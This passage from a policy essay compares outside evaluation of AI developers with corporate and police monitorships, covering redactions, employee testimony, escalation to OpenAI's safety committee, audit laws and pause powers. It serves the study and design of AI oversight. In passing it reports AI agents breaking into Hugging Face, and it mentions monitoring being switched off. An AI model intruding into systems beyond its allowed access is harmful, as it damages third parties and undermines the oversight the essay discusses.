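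This is a serious objection to Anthropic's offer of reasoned conclusions in place of full publication. If experts disagree about what the evidence means, the conclusions may depend on which experts saw it. But publishing everything about how AI speeds up research could also speed up the race between developers, which is what many people concerned about these risks most want to avoid. Delaying publication would often be a good compromise. Details of a training method may help a competitor a lot this month and very little in two years, so the contract could require the developer to justify any redaction it wants to keep beyond a fixed date.

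### What employees tell evaluators

Some of the most useful evidence comes from conversations. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI's employees unless Apollo can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff switched off one of OpenAI's monitoring systems for two weeks in October. Apollo could look for logs that show the gap and publish what it finds. If it had no access to the logs, it could ask OpenAI to attest that the gap occurred. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it couldn't publish the engineer's account.

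The rule has some merit. Employees can be mistaken or know only part of a story. A formal statement is firmer evidence than a casual remark, and the company is answerable if the statement proves false. But the rule also lets OpenAI block testimony it dislikes. Most police monitors would find that strange, since they often report what officers tell them in surveys and group discussions.

Asking for an attestation can also expose the source. If only four engineers knew about the two-week gap, OpenAI could probably guess which of them had mentioned it, especially since it must approve in advance which employees Apollo may meet. Apollo should look for records first and ask for an attestation only when it finds none. It would also help if OpenAI had to confirm a statement, dispute it or explicitly decline to answer. At present, readers who learn that OpenAI declined to attest can't tell whether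 it thought the statement was false or merely inconvenient.

#### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang shows how risky such conversations can seem to staff. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

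In their letter, the three researchers denied leaking to the press. The accusation that they told an evaluator too much is separate, and outsiders can't judge it without knowing what they shared and what OpenAI's procedures allowed. Sharing information with METR had been part of Korbak's job during the Hugging Face investigation, so the dispute may be about how much sharing was allowed.

OpenAI is entitled to limit what staff may tell evaluators, because otherwise any employee could give away the company's most valuable secrets. But if staff can't tell where the limit is, the cautious ones will say nothing, and evaluators will hear mainly from people whose managers have told them what they may discuss. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but it doesn't protect them for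 telling a private evaluator.

OpenAI could fix most of this with a short written policy that lists the subjects any employee may discuss with an approved evaluator, names someone who can quickly answer questions about the rest, and promises not to punish honest mistakes. Such mistakes should rarely do much damage, since the evaluators have already agreed to keep secrets. OpenAI should also let evaluators tell the Safety and Security Committee if staff seem afraid to talk, without naming anyone.

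### A standard for disclosing conditions

Evaluators now each choose how to disclose their working conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard is meant to make these disclosures more consistent. It sets conditions for independence, access and openness, and a checklist in the report shows whether the evaluation met them. Transluce has promised to use AEF-1 to document its working conditions in its final report on OpenAI.

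A common form for publishing the conditions helps readers compare reports, and it gives evaluators a reason to refuse terms that would look bad beside everyone else's. An evaluator could still accept a harsh redaction right, disclose it accurately and produce a report of little use. Bak-Coleman's criticisms of how the checklist treats former jobs show that the choice of questions matters a lot.

Redactions would benefit from a common scale. METR puts a redaction statement at the top of its reports, and the wording varies with the circumstances. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR stated that, except where the text noted otherwise, no company had removed anything important to its conclusions. In its review of Anthropic's August report, it stated that the text described every important redaction. The November assessment needed a much longer explanation. Four grades would cover all of these:

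- The developer removed nothing.
- It removed material that didn't matter to the conclusions.
- It removed important material, which the report describes.
- It removed important material that the report can't adequately describe.

The November assessment would fall between the last two grades, and a journalist with ten minutes to read it would see that immediately.

Evaluators could also publish the version of a review they wrote before the developer responded. METR (2026) did this in May with its review of Anthropic's February risk report. The original review agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise its report, so it also wrote an updated review. It published both versions and explained the differences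 in an appendix. Readers could see which criticisms Anthropic had answered and confirm that METR hadn't quietly dropped the others.

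## What authority stands behind the monitor?

METR could publish its criticisms of Anthropic's risk report, but nothing obliged Anthropic to answer them. A company monitor reports to prosecutors who can revive criminal charges, and a police monitor reports to a judge who can enforce an order. By contrast, an evaluator at an AI developer can usually only publish a worrying finding or take it to people inside the company.

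The Gujarat trial suggests why the authority behind a monitor matters. More honest audits cut pollution mainly at the dirtiest plants, which were the ones the regulator was prepared to close.

### What prosecutors and judges can do

Under the Justice Department's standard terms, a company has about five months to adopt its monitor's recommendations. If the company thinks one is impractical or too expensive, it can propose an alternative, and prosecutors step in if the two can't agree. A monitor who discovers new misconduct normally tells the company's senior lawyers or compliance officers, but goes straight to prosecutors if senior managers may be involved.

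Companies take this seriously because, under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors already have the company's admission of the facts, and they alone decide whether it has broken the agreement. The Swedish telecoms company Ericsson settled a bribery case this way in 2019. Prosecutors later concluded that it had held back evidence. In 2023 Ericsson agreed to plead guilty and pay another $206 million, and its monitor stayed a year longer than planned.

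Prosecutors don't always use this power. They let HSBC's agreement expire on schedule in December 2017, although its monitor had earlier reported that the bank was improving too slowly. In 2024 they decided that Boeing had broken an earlier settlement, but the next year they dropped the guilty plea they had negotiated.

Judges can go further. In 2013 Judge Murray Snow ruled that sheriff's deputies in Maricopa County, Arizona, had discriminated against Latino drivers, and he ordered reforms under a monitor who reported to him. The monitor could not punish the sheriff, Joe Arpaio, for defying the judge's orders, but Snow could. In May 2016 he held Arpaio in contempt, and he then gave the monitor authority over some of the department's internal investigations.

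### The route inside OpenAI

Transluce has published the steps it can take if it disagrees with OpenAI about access, redactions or other conditions:

1. It raises the matter with its contact person at OpenAI.
2. If they can't settle it, the matter goes to OpenAI's executives.
3. It can then go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation.

If that isn't enough, Transluce can raise concerns with the committee directly. This may be the most valuable part of the arrangement because warnings can stall before they reach the committee. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to emails the newspaper saw, executives had asked for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security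 checks. An evaluator with the same concern who followed the steps in order would have to go through a contact person and then the executives before reaching the committee.

The published terms set no deadline for any step. If the contact person and the executives each took ten days, almost half of Transluce's six-week pilot would pass before the committee heard about the problem. The terms also don't require the committee to reply. An evaluator who gets no answer can complain in public, as Apollo has done, or leave and explain why.

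A short addition to the contract would help. It could limit each step to three working days and require the committee to answer in writing. It should also let the evaluator, like company monitors, skip the first two steps when the concern is urgent or involves the executives.

### How independent is the Safety and Security Committee?

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Sam Altman as a member. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

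The committee's powers now rest partly on an agreement with California. State attorneys general oversee charities, and a charity controlled OpenAI, so the company needed the consent of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to restructure in 2025. Bonta said he had won concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

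Under the agreement, the committee can require OpenAI to take safety measures and can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The chair must sit on the foundation's board but not on the company's, though he can attend the company's board meetings. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

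On paper, the committee can act faster than most prosecutors because it can stop a product before launch. Transluce calls it an independent oversight committee. It is independent in that Altman and his managers don't sit on it, but it is far less independent of the company than a prosecutor or judge would be.

When the restructuring took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors, including most of the committee, also sat on the company's board, so they would have been checking decisions at a company they helped direct. Paul Christiano, who joined the committee later, once led alignment research at OpenAI.

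The foundation also has a financial reason not to halt a release. It came out of the restructuring with about 26% of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. If halting a release cut the company's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $1.3 billion on paper. The rule about considering only the mission doesn't remove this incentive, since the foundation can reason that having more money lets it do more good.

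Outsiders also can't tell whether the committee has ever used its main power. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. The committee could publish the number of releases it delayed each year without revealing which ones.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta could also back the evaluators, since he can go to court if a charity breaks its commitments. But the evaluators' process for raising concerns ends at the committee, and their confidentiality promises may prevent them from telling his office what they found. OpenAI could fix this by agreeing to let evaluators send him their unredacted reports if the committee doesn't respond.

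At Anthropic, the closest equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Charnock and colleagues suggest should hear serious concerns. The trust's main power is to choose a majority of the company's directors. It could therefore replace people who ignored an evaluator, but this would be a slow way to deal with a dangerous training run.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Legislators and officials have begun to write outside audits into laws, codes and pledges. The developer hires the auditor in all four texts below, but the consequences of a bad result differ widely.

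| Text | Status | Who hires the auditor | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits required from 2028 | Developer | The state attorney general can seek penalties if the developer broke the law |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code, backed by the binding AI Act | Developer | The European Commission can demand changes, restrict a model or fine the developer |
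| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US House of Representatives | Developer; the largest must choose a licensed organisation | The Secretary of Commerce can order the developer to stop |
| White House Accord | Voluntary pledge; auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Developer | No legal penalty |

#### Illinois

Illinois has the first state law to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement begins a year later.

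Developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. As Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains, only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Since $3 million is less than 0.6% of the annual revenue of any developer that needs an audit, bad publicity would probably worry most of them more.

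The audit mainly tests whether a developer follows the safety framework it wrote for itself. A developer that promised very little could pass easily. But developers must publish their frameworks, so critics can at least point out weak promises. The auditor also makes it harder for a developer to publish strong promises and then ignore them.

New York's legislature originally passed a similar requirement. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the final law omitted it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry. The technology industry also lobbied hard against the Illinois law, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not join in.

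#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Developers don't have to sign it, but those that don't must show by other means that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

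Signatories promise to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models (quoted in Charnock et al.). The developer finds and appoints the evaluators. It can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but it could become a loophole if developers offered terms that no serious evaluator would accept.

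The developer gives the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including any reports from outside evaluators. Officials there can act on a poor evaluation, though it doesn't trigger a penalty automatically. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand changes, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine would be €900 million.

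The Code's evaluators test models, however, so they might find a model acceptable without ever learning that the company's monitoring system was switched off.

#### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July, and it was referred to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It was still in committee in early September.

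In one of the bill's two kinds of examination, a large developer would hire a third party each year to audit whether it followed its own safety framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, though the developer could pay the auditor as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The developer would receive the report first, then publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

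The largest developers, those that over the previous three years took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development, would also need ongoing assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Department of Commerce. The IVO would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate as well as whether it had kept its promises. To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding. Officials would still have to decide whether an organisation like Transluce, which relies partly on donations from developers' employees, counts as independent.

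An IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer couldn't persuade it to soften a draft before officials saw it. The IVO could also ask for any records, systems or staff it reasonably needed, and would have to describe any important limits on its access.

The developer would still choose its IVO, and the bill doesn't stop it from switching to another after a harsh report. But the government could order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate assessment findings", much as the engineering colleges repeated readings in Gujarat. An IVO could also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. In the earlier model, repeat assessments raise *q*, the chance that someone discovers leniency, and the risk to the licence raises *S*, what the IVO loses if that happens. The bill also lowers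 *S* by protecting IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they are guilty of wilful misconduct. Some protection is probably necessary, since few small organisations would accept the work if one honest mistake could bankrupt them.

The bill would also require an IVO that found an imminent risk of catastrophe to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

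Suppose an IVO reached that conclusion on 1 March. It would have to notify the Secretary by 4 March. If the Secretary served a provisional order on 5 March, the developer could request a hearing until 15 March and would get a decision by 14 April. The provisional order would lapse by 19 April unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed. A developer that defied an order could face penalties of $10 million a day.

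The IVO would warn the Secretary, who would decide how to respond. Company and police monitorships divide the work in the same way. The IVO would not have to weigh the costs of a shutdown, but a politically appointed official could ignore its warning.

If it passed, the bill would probably override Illinois's audit requirement, because it bars states from imposing their own rules on third-party audits of catastrophic risk. Whether that left supporters of strong audits better or worse off would depend on how well Commerce enforced the new system. The bill's prospects don't look strong. Duball reports that President Trump opposes federal legislation and that House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus in Congress "elusive".

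#### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has preferred a voluntary agreement. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give their oversight staff enough power, submit to independent audits, and have an independent board committee review their progress. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce them.

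The Accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee by the end of January. There is no deadline for the auditor to finish. The news came out on 3 December, so any company that hadn't already started looking had four weeks to hire an auditor, which is hardly enough time for an open competition.

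The Super Intelligence Force, the task force that oversees the Accord, has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards. Such a body could tell auditors what to check, but companies that write the standards for their own audits have an interest in making them lenient.

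Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, writes for the libertarian Cato Institute that the Accord is in many ways a positive step, though it leaves questions open. In Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*, the head of a firm that sells such audits sees a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm could gain from stricter rules about who is qualified, but the question is fair because a company could meet the December deadline by hiring almost anyone.

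The FTC could still treat a broken promise as illegal deception of consumers, as it did in Facebook's case. But Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

### Is publication enough?

People who want more outside scrutiny of AI developers disagree about how much power should back it. Some would start with published reports, others want a profession of auditors, and still others want a supervisor who can stop a developer.

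Charnock and colleagues start with publication, but they also want a route to the board and a senior employee at each developer who is formally accountable for its response. Evaluators would later go to a government body only if the company had failed to deal with a particularly serious problem.

This approach is attractive mainly because developers can adopt it immediately. Published findings also give customers, investors, courts and legislators something to act on. METR's review of gpt-oss led OpenAI to adopt about half of its 17 recommendations, although METR had no power to enforce them. Experts still disagree about how to interpret much of the evidence, so it may be too early to let anyone halt a company's work because of it.

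However, OpenAI didn't adopt the other half, and METR could only report that. Publication is also slow. An evaluator that reports every quarter might discover a danger the day after a report and have no public outlet for three months. In an emergency the evaluator would depend on the board, whose independence is uncertain.

AVERI, the institute Brundage heads, is aiming for professional auditing, in which auditors would work to shared standards and state how much assurance their level of access lets them give. Financial auditors cannot give orders, but they have a lot of influence because a listed company needs their opinion on its accounts. AI auditors could gain similar influence if insurers, large customers or governments required an audit before dealing with a developer.

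The difficulty, as Cotra pointed out, is that the science of AI risk is still too immature for "auditing". If auditors adopt standards too early, they may check whether a company has the right documents but not whether its models are safe. Detailed standards don't guarantee good audits either, as Enron's showed.

Rosenbacke and colleagues think someone outside the company must eventually be able to stop it. They write that at most AI developers an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". They argue that no structure today connects the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. One model is the stock exchange, which halts trading when prices fall by an amount fixed in advance, so nobody has to make that decision in a panic.

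But for now they demand only that a developer publish who can stop a system, when that power took effect, whether anyone has ever used or tested it, and figures such as how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. Next, a contract would give an outsider the right to stop the company, and a law would make that right permanent. They regard an untested power to stop as "a claim, not a fact". OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, has a named chair and a dated agreement, but the public has no evidence that its power works.

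A power to stop a developer's actions could be worthwhile even if most stops are mistakes. Suppose a developer takes 100 risky actions a year, two of which are really dangerous. A supervisor who stops 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly stops 5% of the safe ones would stop 1.8 dangerous actions and 4.9 safe ones in an average year, so nearly three in four stops would be wrong. If each wrong stop cost $10 million, the supervisor would still be worthwhile as long as a dangerous action would otherwise cause more than about $27 million of harm on average. The case for a power to stop is therefore strong for actions that might cause a catastrophe and weak for ordinary product decisions.

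Critics can also argue that stopping one developer helps a less careful rival. This is a good reason to apply the power to every leading developer, and to keep stops short when only one has accepted it. A monitor that could halt a valuable launch would also come under much more pressure from the company, and staff might be less willing to talk to it. Leaving the final decision to someone else, as prosecutors' monitors do, would reduce both problems.

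Developers could try a limited version by contract now. The contract would list a few actions, such as continuing a training run after its monitoring has failed or giving a new agent open access to the internet. If the evaluator formally warned that one of these was dangerous, the developer would have to pause it for up to 72 hours while the Safety and Security Committee, or its equivalent, made a written decision. The evaluator could issue at most four warnings a year, which would limit the total delay to 12 days. The developer would publish how many warnings it received and how many the committee upheld, and the two sides could rehearse a pause.

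## When should monitoring end, and who decides?

An evaluator loses its access, and any right to call for a pause, when its contract runs out. A monitorship can end on a fixed date, when the monitored body proves it complies, or when one party decides to stop.

| What ends it | Monitor's incentive | Monitored body's incentive |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Little reason to prolong the work, unless someone can extend the term | Wait for the date and change as little as possible |
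| Proof of compliance | Keep finding faults, because compliance ends the fees | Comply sooner, or at least look compliant |
| One party's decision | Please whoever decides | Win over whoever decides, or end the work itself after a bad report |

Most monitorships have a planned end date that a prosecutor or judge can change. A company's settlement sets a date, but prosecutors can extend the term, as they did with Ericsson, or shorten it. A police consent decree usually has a target of about five years, but the judge wants proof of compliance before releasing the city.

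### Los Angeles: five years became twelve

The Los Angeles decree took effect in June 2001, after a scandal in which police officers beat suspects and tampered with evidence. The city expected five years of oversight, according to Police1, a news site for police officers.

In 2006 the city and the Justice Department asked Judge Gary Feess to end monitoring in areas where the police already complied. Feess refused and extended the whole decree. He and the monitor, Michael Cherkasky, who later monitored HSBC, wanted two full years of compliance in every area.

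The Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge lifts LAPD consent decree* (2013) recounts how the police chief, William Bratton, grew impatient after first welcoming the decree as a blueprint for reform. He later argued that the department had broken with its past, since about two-thirds of its 10,000 officers had joined under the decree. This turnover was a reason for hope, but new officers can learn old habits from their colleagues.

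In July 2009 Feess replaced the decree with a looser arrangement. The U.S. District Court's *Transition Agreement* (2009) gave the monitoring to the city's civilian Police Commission and let the Justice Department bring the city back to court if the commission did it badly. Feess ended this arrangement in May 2013. The court had supervised the police for twelve years, the first eight with an outside monitor. The last four were a test of whether the city could check its own police while a judge could still step in.

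Police consent decrees can cost millions of dollars a year, but the published totals can include training and other reforms, so they can overstate what a city would save by dismissing its monitor. Police Magazine's *Who Monitors the Consent Decree Monitors* (2021), a hostile editorial, puts the cost of the reforms and the monitor at more than $10 million a year. The Marshall Project's *Federal Oversight of Police Has Cost Cleveland Millions. What's Changed?* (2022) reported that Cleveland had spent $60 million and had no end date. PORAC's *Evaluating Police Consent Decrees* (2026), published by a California police officers' association that wants a different system, gives a typical range of $3 million to $10 million a year.

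### Oakland: the chief's question

Oakland's police spent 23 years under federal oversight, longer than any other American department. In 2000, 119 people sued the city, accusing a group of officers known as the Riders of beating residents and planting evidence. The city settled in 2003 and agreed to 51 reforms. The plaintiffs' lawyers, John Burris and Jim Chanin, thought the oversight would last five years at most, according to KTVU's *Oakland police in compliance with all 51 reforms*.

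Monitoring Oakland's police cost roughly $1 million a year. Fernandez (2019), in *Judge*, put the total at $16.7 million or more by August 2019. The city council once delayed renewing the contracts of the monitor, Robert Warshaw, while members questioned whether the city still needed him. East Bay Express' *Oakland City Council Questions Need for Court-Appointed Police Monitor, Delays Renewing Contracts* reports that the city had by then paid nearly $6 million to one of his firms since 2010 and $495,000 to another since 2014.

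In early 2020 the Police Commission fired the police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick. She told the local television station KTVU that Warshaw had a million-dollar contract and asked, "Where is the incentive to find you in compliance?" She also said that some reforms had no measurable target and that new demands appeared whenever the department came close to finishing. KTVU's *2 former OPD chiefs, city councilman criticize federal oversight of police* (2020) reports another complaint, that Warshaw was both the monitor and the department's compliance director. He was therefore judging reforms he also helped direct.

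Kirkpatrick was preparing to sue the city, so she was not neutral, but her question was a good one. Chanin agreed that the oversight had gone on far too long. He still opposed ending it because the reforms weren't complete, and he noted that Oakland had paid much more to settle claims of police abuse than it had paid for monitoring. He also said that he and Burris had at first opposed Warshaw, a former police chief, but agreed to him because the department insisted.

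Ending the monitoring took another six years. In June 2022 Judge William Orrick gave the department one year to show that it could sustain its reforms, but that period stretched to four years, according to Courthouse News' *Oakland Police Department nears end of federal monitoring after 23 years*. In January 2023 a report found that internal investigators had mishandled the case of a sergeant who failed to report a crash in his police car and fired his gun inside a city building. The mayor dismissed the chief, and Orrick kept the monitor. In August 2024 Warshaw found that the department still fell short on internal investigations.

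In May 2026 Warshaw reported for the first time that the department complied with all 51 reforms. By September it had again fallen short, missing its target of completing 85% of investigations into serious misconduct within 180 days. Some civil rights groups asked Orrick to wait at least another year. He ended the oversight on 29 September anyway, saying that the court should "get out of the way", according to ABC News' *Judge ends federal oversight of Oakland police department after 23 years* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers did not object.

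Nobody can tell whether Warshaw's fees prolonged the monitorship, because no second team repeated his assessments. The 2023 delay had a real cause, and he eventually made the finding that ended his own contract, but he might have made it sooner if he had been paid differently. In Gujarat, re-checks by engineering colleges caught auditors who were too lenient, and the same kind of re-check could catch a monitor who was too strict.

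### The difficulty of passing every test at once

Barge and colleagues write that before monitoring ends, a police department typically has to reach "full and effective" compliance and then maintain it for a set time, often called a sustainment period. This keeps a city from ending monitoring through a brief effort just before a hearing. It also gives the monitor time to see whether the reforms last through a change of chief or a scandal.

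The test becomes very hard to pass when a department must meet every requirement at the same time. Suppose it has a 98% chance of meeting each of 51 requirements in any quarter, and the results are independent. It would meet all 51 in a given quarter only about 36% of the time (0.98⁵¹), and in four given quarters in a row less than 2% of the time. If the judge instead ended each requirement after the department had met it for four quarters, about 47 of the 51 would end after the first year.

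A well-run department tends to do well at most things, so real results aren't independent and the true odds of passing would be better. Even so, a very good department can still fail an all-or-nothing test for years. Feess applied such a test when he refused to release Los Angeles from parts of its decree.

Releasing requirements one at a time is also risky, because a department may move staff away from any task that nobody checks. Oakland slipped within months of meeting its target, even while Warshaw was still monitoring it. A monitor should therefore still occasionally check the requirements that a judge has released.

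#### Moving targets

Departments complain about moving targets when a monitor defines a vague requirement late or a judge adds a new requirement. A late definition is hard to defend because the monitor can define the term at the start. If a decree requires "timely" investigations, for example, the monitor can say then that this means completing 85% within 180 days.

New requirements are sometimes justified. When Feess approved the transition in Los Angeles, he added a duty to report on problems in the gang units, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. ends oversight of L.A. police*. This was reasonable because the original abuses had come from such units. But a city that expects new demands whenever it nears the end of monitoring has less reason to comply quickly.

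A sensible rule would let the monitor change a target only with the judge's approval and published reasons. Changing one target shouldn't restart the clock for the others. The judge also needs some discretion over when to end monitoring, as Orrick showed when he decided one missed target didn't justify another year of monitoring.

### The 2021 reforms

The Justice Department held more than 50 meetings with monitors, police chiefs, residents and others before it changed its rules in September 2021. It found that decrees often suggested a target of five years, but that the date tended to pass without a formal assessment. Its *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Announces Results of Monitor Review* lists 19 actions, and the table shows those most relevant to how long a monitor stays.

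| Reform | What it should do | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cap on fees | Limit each year's bill | The number of years |
| Terms of two or three years, then a review by the judge | Make the monitor justify staying | The city has a say in the monitor's next term |
| Public bills and methods | Let residents question the cost | Someone has to read them |
| Hearing on termination within five years | Make the judge consider release | The city must still prove its case |
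| Release from one section at a time | Reward partial progress | Released sections can slip |

The judge's review is a better answer to Kirkpatrick's question than the fee cap, because a monitor who prolongs the work has to justify the delay in front of the people paying for it.

The department also suggested tying the fee cap to the city's progress, but didn't say whether the cap should rise or fall as the city improved. A rising cap would give the monitor a reason to exaggerate the improvement, and a falling one would give it a reason to play the improvement down. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Haugh and Chen want company monitors to be paid for measurable results instead of by the hour. That would remove the motive to prolong the work, but someone other than the monitor would have to measure the results.

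There is almost no evidence on whether the reforms worked. They applied only to future decrees, and few followed. The department agreed on a fairly narrow one with Springfield, Massachusetts, in April 2022, but a five-year hearing there would not be due until 2027. It negotiated much larger ones with Louisville and Minneapolis, but neither took effect. The department did keep its promise to pay for a starter guide for new monitors, which Barge and colleagues wrote.

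Police Magazine doubted from the start that the reforms would do much. It proposed replacing private monitors with salaried government lawyers, who would cost far less and gain nothing from a longer case. But government lawyers have to stop monitoring when their superiors tell them to, and those superiors changed policy in 2025.

### Ending too early

In May 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, issued the memorandum that now governs company monitors. It tells prosecutors to impose a monitor only when one is necessary and the benefits outweigh the costs. They must consider the risk of further crimes, whether a regulator already oversees the company, and how well the company's own controls work. Galeotti said he was concerned that monitors can be expensive and interfere with lawful business. The division also reviewed each existing monitorship to decide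 whether it was still needed.

By then the department had released Glencore from its two monitorships, well before their three-year terms were up. Glencore's bill was large enough to make the concern about cost reasonable. But the monitors' reports were confidential, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the work was finished or the department had lost interest in it.

Haugh and Chen expected monitorships to become rare under the new administration, and thought a pause might be useful for rethinking the approach. They also criticise the lack of any measure of success. Without one, the department can't know that a company no longer needs a monitor, so ending a monitorship early is hard to justify. Each time the department releases a company early, it could at least publish a page of reasons, including which of the monitor's recommendations remain unfinished.

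#### Minneapolis and Louisville

The US Justice Department moved to drop its proposed consent decrees for Minneapolis and Louisville on 21 May 2025, four days before the fifth anniversary of George Floyd's murder by a Minneapolis police officer. It also closed its investigations of several other police forces and withdrew the findings from those investigations.

The department said the earlier investigations had relied on flawed methods and incomplete data, and had wrongly treated statistical disparities as proof of intentional discrimination. It also objected to years of federal micromanagement and to the cost of monitors. Harmeet Dhillon, head of its Civil Rights Division, argued such decrees took control of policing away from local communities.

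Kristen Clarke, who had led the division during the investigations, replied that career lawyers had based the findings on data, body camera footage and information from officers. Both cities had also agreed to the decrees, which weakened the argument about local control. The mayor of Minneapolis, Jacob Frey, promised to carry out the reforms anyway.

Neither city had a federal monitor yet, because the judges had not approved the decrees. Both judges later dismissed the cases. If they had signed the decrees earlier, the Justice Department would have needed their permission to end them. Oakland's monitoring was better protected from a change of government because private plaintiffs had brought the case, so the Justice Department could not drop it.

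Minneapolis kept some outside scrutiny because it had made a separate agreement with Minnesota's human rights agency in 2023, and that agreement, which had its own independent evaluator, continued. A monitorship is harder to end prematurely when two authorities support it and only one withdraws its support.

### What happens when an AI pilot runs out?

Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI began in early December and should finish around mid-January 2027. Apollo Research's pilot lasts four months. OpenAI can end its work with either monitor by letting the pilot expire, without dismissing them.

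A short pilot is a reasonable way to begin because both sides can discover practical problems before committing to more. A fixed end date also means the evaluator has no reason to invent faults in order to stay, though it may still want to protect its chance of a second assessment. Transluce and OpenAI will probably be settling the terms of the fuller assessment planned for early 2027 while OpenAI reads Transluce's draft report and decides what to redact.

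They could avoid this by signing the agreement for the next assessment before OpenAI sees the draft. In the earlier model, that would bring *d*, the added chance of losing future work, close to zero for that assessment. If OpenAI isn't ready to commit, it could promise to publish its reasons if it later declines to continue. That would make it harder for OpenAI to present a reaction to bad news as a scheduling problem.

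Anthropic's pledge of permanent access avoids the problem of renewal as long as Anthropic keeps it, but no outside body can enforce it, so one party can end this arrangement too. A long notice period would help. If Anthropic had to give METR six months' notice, METR could publish two quarterly reports before it left.

### Should AI evaluation end at all?

Company and police monitorships end because they are remedies for past violations and are no longer needed once the violations stop. Inspections in industries such as nuclear power and meat production, which Charnock and colleagues compare with embedded assessments, have no such end. A nuclear plant can run safely for ten years and still need inspectors, since the danger remains as long as the plant operates.

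AI developers are more like nuclear plants in this respect, but they are harder to monitor because they keep replacing the systems that inspectors examine. A judge can learn something about a police department from two years of good behaviour because most of its officers and rules stay the same. A developer may replace its best model several times in that period, and it can change the controls around a model in an afternoon. If an evaluator found in March that a model was safe to use internally, that would be weak evidence about the model the developer's staff were using in September.

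So it makes little sense to ask when a developer has passed for good, but criteria for ending monitoring can still be useful for individual areas. For example, an evaluator could stop intensively testing a developer's monitoring system after it had worked well for a year, move its staff to something more worrying, and return when the system changed. This resembles releasing a police department from one section of a consent decree, except that the release would end automatically after a major change.

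#### Rotating people or renewing contracts

Charnock and colleagues recommend that monitors be present continuously. The main danger is that monitors will grow familiar with the firm they monitor. Familiarity seems to have made the factory auditors in Short and colleagues' study more lenient.

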